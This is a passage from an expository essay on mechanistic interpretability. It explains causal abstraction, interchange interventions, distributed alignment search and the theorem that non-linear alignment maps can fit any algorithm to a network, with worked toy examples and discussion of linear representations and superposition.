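Both answers are right, because (1, 0, 1, 0) has two mismatched pairs, while (1, 1, 1, 0) has one matching pair and one mismatched pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard print the last two weights as +0.99, but this must be a mistake, because the output for (1, 0, 1, 0) would then be 1.98, giving the wrong answer. A larger network of the same design in *Causal Abstraction* subtracts the corresponding terms.

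Causal abstraction matches the circuit to the network by assigning units to variables. B1 covers units U1 and U2, and is 1 if they are equal. B2 covers U3 and U4 in the same way. C covers the output unit, and is 1 if Y is 0. No variable covers the second row. The first pair can be mismatched in two ways, which leave U1 and U2 at (1, 0) or (0, 1), and B1 is 0 in both cases.

Researchers test a match like this with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, the "source", and record the values of the units that belong to a variable. They then run it on another input, the "base", but give those units their recorded values. Suppose the base is (1, 0, 1, 0) and the source is (1, 1, 1, 0). On the source, U1 and U2 are both 0. Using these values in the base run gives a first row of 0, 0, 1, 0, so the output becomes 0.01 and the answer changes to "not alike". The circuit gives the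 same result, because taking B1 = 1 from the source while B2 stays at 0 makes C = 0.

U1 alone can't represent B1. If the base is (0, 1, 1, 0), U1 is already 0, so replacing it with the 0 from the source changes nothing and the answer remains "alike". In the circuit, B1 would change from 0 to 1 and the answer would become "not alike".

The match holds only for states that some input produces. For example, no input makes both U1 and U2 equal to 5. If someone set both to 5 when the second pair matched, B1 would be 1 and the circuit would answer "alike". But the network would output 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "not alike". Beckers and Halpern required π_X to assign a value to every low-level state, while Geiger and colleagues let it leave some states out. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, the pair (5, 5) has no translation, much as 1.4 volts is neither low nor high.

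W3 and W4 are unnecessary in this small network, because mismatched objects always differ by 1. They matter in the larger version, which represents each object by two numbers: (0.012, −0.301) for a pentagon, (−0.812, 0.456) for a square and (0.682, 0.333) for a triangle. The pentagon's numbers differ from the square's by a total of 1.58, but from the triangle's by only 1.30. A network that only compared these totals would wrongly label the two mismatched pairs "not alike". Subtracting almost all of both totals corrects this. Geiger and colleagues provide code that checks the match for all 81 inputs, the 6,561 combinations of a base and a source, and the 531,441 combinations of a base with a separate source for each variable.

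### Dividing the same states differently

Turning B1 and B2 into D1 and D2, the alternative variables for the same circuit, requires a translation, a reversible function that re-describes the whole state in new variables. Grouping variables isn't enough, because B1 would have to belong to two groups. D1 has the same value as B1, and D2 represents whether B1 and B2 are equal. The translation loses no information, because each new state comes from exactly one old state.

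A translation also determines how the new variables behave. To find the new model's next state, one converts its present state back into the old variables, applies the old functions, and converts the result into the new variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard start with a circuit with variables D1 and D2 and translate it into the one with B1 and B2. In the first circuit, the output C copies D2.

| D1 | D2 | B1 | B2 | C |
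|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table shows why B1 is a cause of the output and D1 isn't, although they have the same value whenever the circuit runs undisturbed. The input (0, 0, 0, 1) puts the circuit in the second row. Setting D1 to 0 without changing D2 moves the circuit to the fourth row, where C is still 0. Setting B1 to 0 without changing B2 moves it to the third row, where C is 1. Choosing a set of variables therefore also means choosing which changes count as changing only one thing.

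Suppose an engineer has wired a circuit with separate gates for D1 and D2, and wants the effect of setting B1 to 0. The engineer must both set D1 to 0 and replace D2's gate with one that outputs 1 if the last two inputs differ. To get the effect of setting B1 to 1, the engineer sets D1 to 1 and gives D2 a gate that outputs 1 if the last two inputs are equal. Replacing the gate changes how D2 responds to its inputs, whereas an ordinary intervention just holds a variable at a value.

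The theory allows such operations if they combine as ordinary interventions do. The order of two operations must not matter if they target different variables, and the later one must override the earlier one if they target the same variable. Geiger and colleagues give the example of setting one digit of a number. Setting the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397, regardless of any earlier change to that digit, and the units digit can be set before or after with the same result. The digits can therefore serve as separate variables. Reversing a bit fails the test because doing it twice restores the original value, whereas setting a variable to the same value twice has the same effect as setting it once.

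Geiger, Harding and Icard combine translation with grouping to say when a system implements a computation. A high-level model H is an "abstraction under translation" of a low-level model L if one can translate L into new variables and then obtain H by constructive abstraction. They first propose this as a necessary condition for L to implement H. They later say they are inclined to accept it as an analysis of implementation, although an implemented computation may still explain little about the system.

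Whether a system satisfies this condition depends on which translations we allow. The circuit with gates for D1 and D2 implements the algorithm with B1 and B2 if we allow every reversible function. If we draw the four combinations of D1 and D2 as the corners of a square, the translation swaps the two corners where D1 is 0 and leaves the other two in place. No rotation of the square can do this, so someone who allows only rotations can't use this translation to find B1 and B2 in the circuit.

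### Rotating the activations of a network

In the small network built by hand, each variable had its own units. Training doesn't usually produce such tidy networks, and a single unit may contribute to several variables. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network of two units that computes AND:

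- h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
- h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The output is "true" if h1 + h2 is greater than 1.8. Only the input (1, 1) gives a sum above 1.8, at 1.88. The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees, because the units hold the two inputs rotated by that angle.

Suppose a researcher takes h1 to represent the first input and h2 to represent the second. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the algorithm uses the first value from the source and the second from the base, so it computes 1 AND 1 and outputs "true". In the network, h1 is 0.60 in the source run and h2 is 0.94 in the base run. Their sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

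The researcher can instead rotate the activations back through 20 degrees before making the exchange:

- y1 = 0.94·h1 + 0.34·h2
- y2 = −0.34·h1 + 0.94·h2

Apart from rounding, y1 now equals x1 and y2 equals x2. Taking y1 from the source and y2 from the base gives (1, 1). Rotating this forward again gives h1 = 0.60 and h2 = 1.28. These add up to 1.88, and the answer is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

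Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's. This example has four possible bases and four possible sources, so there are sixteen exchanges of the first value. Exchanging y1 gives the right output in all sixteen. Exchanging h1 gives it in fifteen, an accuracy of 94%, even though h1 mixes the two inputs. Leaving the network alone would score 75%, because most exchanges shouldn't change the answer. So a high score is hard to interpret without knowing what a bad choice of variables would score.

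Interchange-intervention accuracy also depends on which interventions a researcher samples. A high average can include a few cases in which the match fails badly, so Beckers and colleagues have proposed measuring the largest discrepancy instead. It also compares only outputs, while an exact transformation requires the whole translated state to agree. If an algorithm has a chain of intermediate variables, a network might give the right output after an intervention even though its later steps don't match the algorithm's.

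### Distributed alignment search

In the network that computes AND, the right rotation follows from the formulas for the two units. In a trained network nobody knows it in advance. Geiger and colleagues use distributed alignment search to learn it from examples:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer of the trained network and decides how many dimensions of that layer each variable of the algorithm will get.
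2. The network processes a base input and a source input, and the researcher records the activations at the chosen layer as two lists of numbers, h_base and h_source.
3. A matrix R rotates both lists into new coordinates.
4. The coordinates reserved for one variable take their values from the source, and all the others keep their values from the base.
5. The inverse matrix, R⁻¹, rotates the mixed list back, and the network continues from there to an output.
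6. The researcher makes the same exchange in the algorithm. If the outputs disagree, gradient descent (a procedure that makes many small corrections) adjusts R to reduce the disagreement.

If P is the operation that keeps the reserved coordinates and sets the others to 0, the new activations are

h_new = R⁻¹(R·h_base − P·R·h_base + P·R·h_source).

The search changes R but not the network's weights. The researcher can use several sources at once, one for each variable, as long as the variables have separate coordinates. R is an alignment map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) defines an alignment map more generally as a reversible function that re-describes each layer with as many coordinates as the layer has units, so that each variable of the algorithm can have its own coordinates.

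The method replaced a slower procedure in which researchers tried one group of units after another and risked missing the best one when there were too many to try. With the new method, researchers must still find by trial how many dimensions a variable needs. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) removes this step by learning a weight between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, which determines how much of that coordinate's value comes from the source. The paper applies the revised method to Alpaca, a language model.

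### Results on two tasks

Geiger and colleagues trained a simple network on the hierarchical equality task until it solved the task perfectly. They then asked whether the network computes two intermediate answers, one for whether the first pair matches and one for whether the second does. Treating groups of units as the variables didn't produce an exact match, but after a learned rotation, interchange-intervention accuracy was 100%.

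Before the rotation, a researcher could have concluded that the network doesn't use the algorithm. The mistake would have come from the choice of coordinates, since the network's weights and behaviour were the same in both tests. The rotation's success is also informative because a rotation only mixes the activations of one layer in fixed proportions, so it can't compare the objects if the network hasn't already done so.

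The other experiment used pairs of sentences that were identical except for one word. A language model had to decide whether the first sentence made the second true. The researchers' algorithm included an intermediate variable for whether the differing word in the first sentence entails the one in the second, as "dog" entails "mammal". Distributed alignment search again found a match with 100% accuracy.

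But Geiger and colleagues found that they could separate the coordinates reserved for this variable into one part for each word. The coordinates held the identities of the two words, which determine the relation between them. If the source contains "dog" and "mammal", transferring both identities lets later stages of the model work out that the first word entails the second and give the answer that the algorithm predicts.

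The perfect score was correct, but it didn't show that the model had already computed the relation at that layer. A variable with the values "entails" and "doesn't entail" merges a huge number of word pairs into two states. This grouping is legitimate because the answer depends only on which of the two states a pair belongs to. But sorting the earlier states by the final answer produces the same grouping, just as an engineer could group voltages by whether they eventually light a lamp. Interchange interventions on the whole set of coordinates therefore can't show whether the model has merged the pairs by that layer.

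In the equality network, Geiger and colleagues could not separate the intermediate variables in this way. They conclude that the network represents whether two objects match, independently of what the objects are, and that it "truly implements a symbolic, tree-structured algorithm". The contrast between the tasks supports this conclusion. However, part of the evidence is that they didn't find representations of the individual objects within the coordinates for each relation, and a search limited to rotations could miss other kinds of representation.

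### What the researcher has to supply

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies distributed alignment search as a "what-then-where" method, because the researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for it in the network. The search finds the directions in a layer that best fit the proposed variables and measures how well they fit.

The algorithm determines how many variables there are, which values they can take, and how to sort the network's internal states. Geiger and colleagues explain that one can label a state by looking at the input that produced it. The state counts as B1 = 1 if the first two objects in that input match, and as B1 = 0 if they don't. If two inputs lead to the same state but the algorithm assigns them different values, no consistent labelling exists and the match fails. Otherwise, the labels are a hypothesis, which the interventions then test.

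The researcher also chooses the site, meaning the layer and the number of dimensions. In the sentence experiment, the relation between the words could be present as a separate quantity in a later layer but not in an early one. Failing to match a variable at one layer therefore doesn't show that the network never computes it.

Within these limits, the test can reject an algorithm that gives the right answer for every input. In the small hand-built network, suppose someone assigns U1 and U2 to D1 instead of B1, and the second row of units to D2. Setting D1 alone should then leave the answer unchanged. But replacing U1 and U2 changed the answer for (1, 0, 1, 0) from "alike" to "not alike", so the algorithm with D1 and D2 fails the test at this site.

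A proposed algorithm might pass if the researcher could re-describe the activations before assigning them to variables. The class of allowed maps determines how much the researcher can re-describe them, so a larger class gives the algorithm more chances to fit. Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, every algorithm fits every network if all reversible maps are allowed.

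## What rules out contrived variables?

Philosophers faced a version of this problem long before anyone matched algorithms to neural networks. Putnam (1988) and Searle (1992) claimed that almost everything computes everything. They assumed that an object implements an automaton if some mapping exists from the object's physical states to the automaton's states. Philosophers call these triviality arguments because we learn nothing about a particular object from a claim that is true of every object.

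### A rock as an automaton

Suppose a rock in the sun warms from 10 to 13 degrees, one degree an hour, while a two-state automaton runs through the sequence A, B, A, B. If 10 and 12 degrees count as A, and 11 and 13 as B, the rock runs through the same sequence. If 12 degrees counts as B and the other temperatures as A, the rock runs through A, A, B, A instead. The same kind of relabeling works for any object whose condition keeps changing.

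Chalmers replied to this by requiring the states to have the right causal connections. This automaton moves to B whenever it is in A. But if a cloud had kept the rock at 12 degrees for another hour, the rock would have stayed in A, so the mapping fails for what would have happened in that case. Chalmers also requires more structure within each state. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, the states of his "combinatorial state automata" consist of several components, much as a number consists of digits. To implement one, a physical system must have a suitable part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rules require.

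Causal abstraction makes both demands, since it uses interchange interventions to test what a network would do in other circumstances and gives each variable of the algorithm its own units or coordinates. But Sutter and colleagues prove that a match can meet both demands and still be trivial if researchers may use any reversible map. They don't discuss Putnam or Searle, but Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument, which plausibly applies to all the earlier causal accounts of implementation too.

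### The theorem and its proof

The theorem of Sutter and colleagues covers every algorithm for a task and every network, provided that five conditions hold:

1. The possible inputs form a list, even if the list never ends. Texts and digital images qualify, because both consist of symbols or colour values from a finite set.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it.
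4. The network is big enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit in a suitable layer, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
5. The network gives the right answer for every input.

The algorithm "fits" if it agrees with the network under every intervention that sets variables to values they would take either on some input or after another such intervention.

The hand-built equality network doesn't meet the second condition, because its first row is 0, 0, 1, 0 for both (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0). But Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random weights, the type of network behind most language models, meet it with probability 1 if we ignore rounding. The third condition can fail in language models with large vocabularies, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that it usually holds in practice.

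A network that meets the conditions and solves the equality task with four binary inputs shows how the proof works. We number the sixteen possible combinations from 1 in binary order, so (1, 0, 1, 0) is input 11 and (1, 1, 1, 0) is input 15. The algorithm we want to fit has one intermediate variable, B1, which represents whether the first pair matches, and does everything else in a single step.

The map first gives new coordinates to the activations that the inputs produce, so that each coordinate alone identifies the input. For example, input 11 could get the coordinates (11, 11) and input 15 could get (15, 15). The first coordinate stands for B1, and a table lists which of its values count as B1 = 1. This is always possible because no two inputs produce the same activations.

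Suppose input 11 is the base and input 15 is the source. Exchanging the first coordinate gives (15, 11). No input produces this pair, so the prover can choose which activations it corresponds to. The algorithm combines B1 = 1 from input 15 with the mismatched second pair of input 11, and outputs "not alike". By the third condition, some activations make the network output "not alike" too. The prover assigns such activations to (15, 11), so the network's output matches the algorithm's. The prover treats the other 239 mixed pairs the same way.

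The map is reversible only if every mixed pair has its own activations. There are always enough activations for this. A small enough change to the activations leaves the network's answer the same, so a whole region of activations leads to each answer. Each region contains uncountably many points, and there are only countably many mixed pairs because there are only countably many inputs. In a network with several layers, the construction is repeated for each layer, and the spare coordinates carry forward the information that later variables need.

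The prover can fit the algorithm with D1 and D2 to the same network. In that algorithm D1, the variable for the first pair, isn't a cause of the answer, so the prover now assigns the exchange of D1 between inputs 15 and 11 to activations that lead to "alike", the correct answer for input 11. Whether the first pair matches is a cause of the answer under one map but not the other. Each verdict is true of the interventions its map defines, but the prover got both by writing the algorithm's answers into the map, and learned nothing from them about how the network works.

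### Maps for trained and untrained networks

The theorem shows that such maps exist but not that they can be found, so Sutter and colleagues tried to learn some. They began with a network of three layers, of sixteen units each, that solved the hierarchical equality task with over 99% accuracy. Each object in the task was a list of four numbers. They trained their maps on 1.28 million exchanges and tested them on 10,000 new ones.

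The experiments compared three kinds of map. The identity map leaves the activations unchanged, so each variable has to be a group of units. The linear map rotates the activations, as in distributed alignment search. The non-linear map is a small neural network in which every step has an exact inverse.

The identity map generally did worst. With the linear map, the algorithm that computes both equalities fitted well in the earlier layers but much less well in the third, which seems to show where the network holds the two equalities. With the non-linear map, the fit was almost perfect in every layer, so this difference disappeared. On a network with random weights, the most powerful map still scored over 80% in the first layer, where always giving the same answer would score about 50%.

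In another experiment, the researchers trained networks to follow a known algorithm. The task had three pairs of objects, and the right answer was "yes" if the second pair matched and at least one of the other pairs did. One algorithm, And-Or, computes whether the second pair matches and whether either of the others does. The other, And-Or-And, computes whether the first and second pairs both match and whether the second and third both match, and answers "yes" if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same answer.

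| Network trained to follow | Algorithm tested | Identity or linear map, from the second layer | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| And-Or-And | And-Or-And | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or-And | And-Or | about 75% | almost 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or | about 100% | about 100% |
| And-Or | And-Or-And | about 65% | about 100% |

The researchers could identify the right algorithm with the simpler maps, but couldn't distinguish the two algorithms with the non-linear map. This is clearer evidence than the equality experiment provides, because the researchers knew the right answer. But they had trained the networks to hold the variables in particular groups of units, which gave the simpler maps an advantage that might not exist with an ordinary network.

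The language experiments used Pythia, a family of models available at different sizes and stages of training. The task, called indirect object identification, was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". The algorithm for this task has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB, so that the answer is the second name, or ABBA, so that the answer is the first.

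Of the four models, with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, only the two largest learned the task. But with random weights, all four matched the algorithm perfectly under a non-linear map. After training, Sutter and colleagues could still align the two smallest models with the algorithm, though less accurately. They suggest that training had concentrated these models' activations in a few directions, which made the information harder to extract.

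They also followed the largest model through its training. It began to learn the task at around step 3,000, but a non-linear map with eight layers fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect fit only later, and linear maps came close only in the fully trained model. But when they repeated this with five other versions of the model, one never learned the task and another aligned poorly even with a non-linear map, perhaps because the researchers had not trained the map well enough.

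### High scores from networks that fail the task

The maps also fitted networks that give wrong answers, although the theorem assumes that the network gives the right ones. The theorem needs this assumption for runs without an intervention. Translating activations into new coordinates and straight back changes nothing, so without an intervention the network gives the same answer under any map. If that answer is wrong, an algorithm that gives the right answer is not an abstraction of the network.

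Interchange-intervention accuracy doesn't detect this failure, because Sutter and colleagues compute it only from runs with an exchange. An exchange usually creates a combination of coordinates that no input produces, and the map can send that combination to activations that lead to the right answer, as long as such activations exist. A network with random weights can't complete the sentence about the mango, but its activations still differ from one sentence to the next. A powerful map can compute the order of the names from these differences and make the rest of the network output the right name.

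In effect, the map does the task. Even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and Sutter and colleagues suggest that these maps, too, may have learned the task. Researchers can check for this by comparing a map's score with the undisturbed network's accuracy and with the score of the same kind of map on an untrained network. A non-linear map's perfect score on the trained 410-million-parameter model is weak evidence that the model uses the algorithm, since the same kind of map also scores perfectly on the model before training.

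Suitable maps were hard to find for one of the equality-task algorithms, which copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its score stayed near 50% under all three kinds of map. Geiger, Harding and Icard say more generally that suitable maps were "strikingly difficult" to find and that even reversible networks with several layers couldn't learn them, but this isn't true of the algorithms that compute equalities or of the algorithm for the Pythia models.

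Sutter and colleagues investigated why the first-object algorithm was hard to fit. With 1,000 training exchanges, the non-linear map fitted over 99% of them, but with 1.28 million it never fitted more than 55%. The activations probably still contained the information about the first object, since no two of 1.28 million inputs had the same activations. But inputs that agreed on both equalities could have extremely similar activations. In the third layer, the closest such inputs were about 0.0003 apart, compared with 0.015 for inputs that differed on at least one equality. The network had almost merged states that the first-object algorithm distinguishes, and the map wasn't powerful enough to separate them.

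So we can learn something about a network from how hard a map is to learn, but this difficulty doesn't reliably exclude contrived variables, because the maps for random networks were learnable too.

### Units and linear maps

The strictest way to exclude contrived maps is to ban all maps and require every variable to be a group of units. Some units carry recognisable information, as Andrej Karpathy showed for a language model in 2015, but many respond to several unrelated things. This rule would also have excluded the algorithm that matched the trained equality network exactly after a rotation.

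Most researchers allow linear maps. They rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode information in linear subspaces, so that weighted sums of the activations are enough to read off a variable. The hypothesis is plausible because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the activations it receives, so it can use a linearly encoded variable directly. Neuroscientists defend linear methods for reading brain activity on similar grounds.

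Restricting the maps to linear ones also blocks the proof. Once a researcher has chosen a rotation, the activations for every mixed state, including (15, 11), follow by arithmetic, so the prover can no longer choose them one at a time.

Researchers have found linear encodings of many variables in language models, including sentiment, the truth of a statement and the grammatical structure of a sentence. But as Geiger, Harding and Icard point out, these researchers assume that linear methods can find any causal structure in the network. Their results therefore show that linear encodings are common, but not that all encodings are linear.

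Some small networks are counterexamples. Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a distance along that direction. If a symbol appeared twice, both occurrences lay on the same line, so no linear subspace held one position separately from the other.

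Whether a representation looks linear can also depend on the choice of variables. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues reported that a model trained on the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found that the representation was linear if the variables recorded whether a piece belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white. A piece is black if it is "mine" and black is to move, or "theirs" and white is to move. Like the translation from B1 and B2 to D1 and D2, this change of variables isn't a rotation. A researcher who considered only black and white could have concluded that the linear representation hypothesis was false for this model.

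Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, while Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. They disagree partly over what "non-linear" means. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which Sutter and colleagues count as non-linear. But a circle lies in a plane, and a rotation can separate that plane from the rest of the activations. Distributed alignment search can then treat the plane as one variable, whatever shape the values form in it.

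The linear restriction limits which subspaces can serve as variables, but it doesn't limit how a researcher groups the points within a subspace into values.

### Simplicity and naturalness

A researcher who doesn't want to assume linearity could allow any map but prefer simple ones. The results for the largest Pythia model make this attractive, because the maps needed for a perfect fit became simpler as the model learned the task. A simpler map can suffice when the network does more of the computation itself.

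It is harder to say how much complexity is acceptable. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A complex probe may predict the variable well because it has memorised the answers or computed them itself. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed measuring how well a probe can memorise arbitrary labels. Others proposed plotting its accuracy against its complexity, or measuring how short a description of the probe can be. According to Sutter and colleagues, none of these proposals settled the debate. They lean towards the linear hypothesis for the Pythia model because the linear map's score rose with the model's performance, but they admit they can't justify this preference formally.

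Simplicity also depends on which operations we treat as basic. The translation between B2 and D2 is a single logical operation, so a programmer would call it simple. But it isn't one of the basic operations for someone who starts from rotations. The number of layers in a reversible network is a third measure of simplicity, and we have no reason to expect all three to rank maps in the same order.

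Another option is to require natural variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this, and also suggest that an independent theory of content could narrow down the maps. They object that either restriction has to rest on something besides interventionism. If the purpose of a causal explanation is to show what would happen under interventions, even a contrived map does this perfectly, and it lets us change one variable while leaving the others as they were.

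How the network works could still motivate a restriction on variables, without a general theory of natural properties. Linear variables are natural for a network in the modest sense that its next layer can use them in one step, which is a reason to try linear maps first. However, later layers can also use information that takes several steps to extract, and different variables would be natural in this sense for a system built from other operations.

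### A variable that works through an idle unit

Linear maps can pick out odd variables too. In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention on a linear subspace may change a network's behaviour by activating a parallel pathway, without controlling the feature that researchers are looking for. They called this an "interpretability illusion". A network with three units shows how it can happen:

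- h1 = x
- h2 = 0
- h3 = x
- y = 2·h2 + h3

The output y always equals the input x, and the information travels through h3. Unit h1 has no effect on the output. Unit h2 could have an effect, but it is always 0.

Suppose a researcher describes h1 and h2 using new variables, u = h1 + h2 and v = h2 − h1, a rotation apart from a change of scale. In the base run, x = 1, so u = 1 and v = −1. In the source run, x = 5, so u = 5. Setting u to 5 in the base run while keeping v at −1 gives h1 = 3 and h2 = 2. The output is then 2·2 + 1 = 5, exactly as if u carried the value of x to the output. This holds for every base and source.

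The researcher would get a perfect score for u and for h3 when testing each separately. But exchanging both at once gives 2·2 + 5 = 9, which is wrong, so testing them together reveals a problem.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise the reply, such illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating an intervention, and whether they are illusions depends on how causation is defined. The small network supports the second point. On an interventionist definition, u causes y, since setting u changes y while v and h3 stay the same. Someone who only wants to control the output can use u, but it will mislead anyone who wants to know how the network normally gets from x to y, because u acts through a normally idle unit.

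One could exclude u by requiring interventions to keep the network close to states that inputs produce, since no input makes h2 equal to 2. This requirement is sensible, but the theorem would still hold under it. In the equality task, the prover can take an input with the required answer and assign a mixed pair to activations arbitrarily close to that input's activations.

### Testing on new inputs

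A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. Sutter and colleagues always tested their maps on new sentences, but the same names could appear in training and testing. When they used different names for training and testing in an additional experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, even a non-linear map couldn't align the algorithm with the untrained model. In the trained model, the non-linear map still fitted perfectly and the linear map fitted fairly well.

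Of all the restrictions, this one separated the trained model from the random one without limiting the form of the map. But it failed in the equality task, where the random network scored over 80% on exchanges the map had not seen in training. Comparing two short lists of numbers is probably easy enough for the map to learn as a general rule. Testing on new inputs can therefore detect a map that memorises, but it can't detect one that has learned to do the task in place of the network.

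Geiger, Harding and Icard, by contrast, leave generalisation out of their definition of implementation, because every map that fits gives us control over the network in principle. They suggest reading the proof of the theorem as a recipe for this control. They think our feeling that a network doesn't "really" implement an algorithm is about explanation.

If we only wanted to explain one fixed behaviour of one system at one time, it is hard to see what more we could demand. But researchers usually see only a small sample of what a system does, and they also want to know how it will behave after further training. The tasks they study rarely have exact boundaries either. Suppose a child can say whether two shapes and two faces show the same relation. If she uses the algorithm with B1 and B2 and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, she should also succeed with shapes and arrows. If she fails,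 the state we called B2 represents at most sameness of faces, not sameness in general.

Jing Huang and colleagues tested this idea on language models in 2025, using only linear maps. One task was to say whether a price lies between two numbers, and a variant might give the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. According to Geiger, Harding and Icard, locating the causal variables inside a model helped predict its behaviour on variants where other methods could fail. Roughly, the models answered correctly when they applied an algorithm they already used to the new input.

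This test is stricter than requiring a high score on exchanges like those in training, because a map built by the theorem's method doesn't cover inputs outside the prover's list. Under this test, explanation is also a matter of degree, since a variable may help predict answers about lira but not about prices written out in words.

An algorithm that fits a network less well can be preferable if it generalises better. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the equality algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different objects as the same. An algorithm with this exception built in fits the network perfectly, but the simpler equality algorithm may explain more. It lets us describe the exception as a mistake, and it may be a better guide to new cases. This is a reason not to choose between algorithms by interchange-intervention accuracy alone.

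### Several algorithms for one network

More than one algorithm may pass all these tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, shows that several algorithms can match the same network and that one algorithm can match different subspaces of it. The same problem arises when researchers start from the network, first finding a circuit (a small set of components that produces the behaviour) and then interpreting it.

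Some of these matches are compatible. A network that fits the algorithm with B1 and B2 also fits one that computes B1 and does the rest in a single step, because the second algorithm just omits B2. Other matches conflict, as in the network with the idle unit, where both u and h3 qualify as the place where the network holds x. A researcher who stopped after finding u would describe the wrong pathway.

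Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks share an algorithm without having to name it. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then check whether a network's internal representations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, neither should be consistently closer, and the score is near 1, whereas a score of 0 means the variant is always closer.

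The method was tested on six hand-written algorithms for deciding whether ten numbers include each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four algorithms sorted the numbers and two counted them, and 100 networks were used for each algorithm. Scores were high for networks that shared an algorithm. They averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also separated Pythia models from GPT-2, an older family of language models, on indirect object identification. The average score was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families.

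These results suggest that researchers can sometimes show that two networks work alike without settling which variables describe them. But Sun and Toneva measure how well a linear transformation turns one network's representations into the other's. Two networks that follow the same algorithm could therefore get a low score if their encodings of its variables are related non-linearly.

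## Are the features found in neural networks the right causal variables?

Matching a network to an algorithm requires a candidate algorithm, and nobody has one for most of what a language model does. Many researchers therefore start from the network instead. They divide its internal state into units without a particular task in mind, work out what each unit responds to, and then trace how the units affect one another and the output. When they choose the units, they also choose how to sort the network's activations into states.

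### The candidate units

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys the units that researchers have used. It measures a unit's importance by its indirect effect. The researcher runs the network on an input and records some property of the output, such as the probability of a certain word, then runs it again with the unit set to another value. The indirect effect is the difference between the two results. Any unit that researchers can set has an indirect effect, so they can use the measure to rank neurons against each other, but it gives no reason to choose neurons as the units.

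| Unit | Two activations are the same state of the unit if |
|---|---|
| Neuron | the neuron has the same value in both |
| Direction | their weighted sums along the direction are equal |
| Sparse-autoencoder feature | the autoencoder gives the feature the same strength in both |
| Transcoder feature | the transcoder, which imitates part of a layer's computation, gives the feature the same strength in both |
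| Curved set of activations | they correspond to the same point on the curve or surface |
| Component of the weights | the component responds to both in the same way |

Most of these units can take a continuous range of values. A researcher who calls a feature "on" treats all its values above some threshold, usually 0, as one state.

Neurons are the simplest choice of causal variable because they are already part of the network, and a researcher can set them one at a time. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in an image classifier that responds both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars.

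A neuron that responds to both cats and cars is still a good variable by most of Woodward's criteria. It has a definite value, a researcher can set that value without changing the other neurons in its layer, and setting it has a determinate result. Researchers gave up on neurons because they could learn that a neuron's rise from 0.2 to 0.9 had changed the output and still not know whether the network was responding to a cat or a car.

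### More features than dimensions

A network can represent more things than it has neurons by giving each one its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it may explain why neurons respond to unrelated things. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three features, using directions at 120 degrees to one another:

- f1 = (1, 0)
- f2 = (−0.5, 0.87)
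- f3 = (−0.5, −0.87)

If the features have strengths a1, a2 and a3, the activation is a1·f1 + a2·f2 + a3·f3. The first neuron's value is a1 − 0.5·a2 − 0.5·a3, so the neuron responds to all three features.

A later layer can read a feature by summing the two neurons' activations, weighted by that feature's direction. When only one feature is active, with a value of 1, the sum is 1 for that feature's direction and −0.5 for each of the other two.

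| Strengths | Linear readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Raising the first feature by 1 therefore lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each. The linear readings always add up to 0, so no activation gives readings of 1, 0 and 0. The three readings can't be set independently, and the second changes as a matter of arithmetic, not as an effect of the first.

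If the strengths are the variables instead, someone can set all three freely, but the activation doesn't determine their values. For example, strengths of 2, 1 and 1 give the same activation as 1, 0 and 0. The usual remedy is to assume that few features are present at once. If no strength is negative and at least one of the three is 0, each activation corresponds to only one set of strengths.

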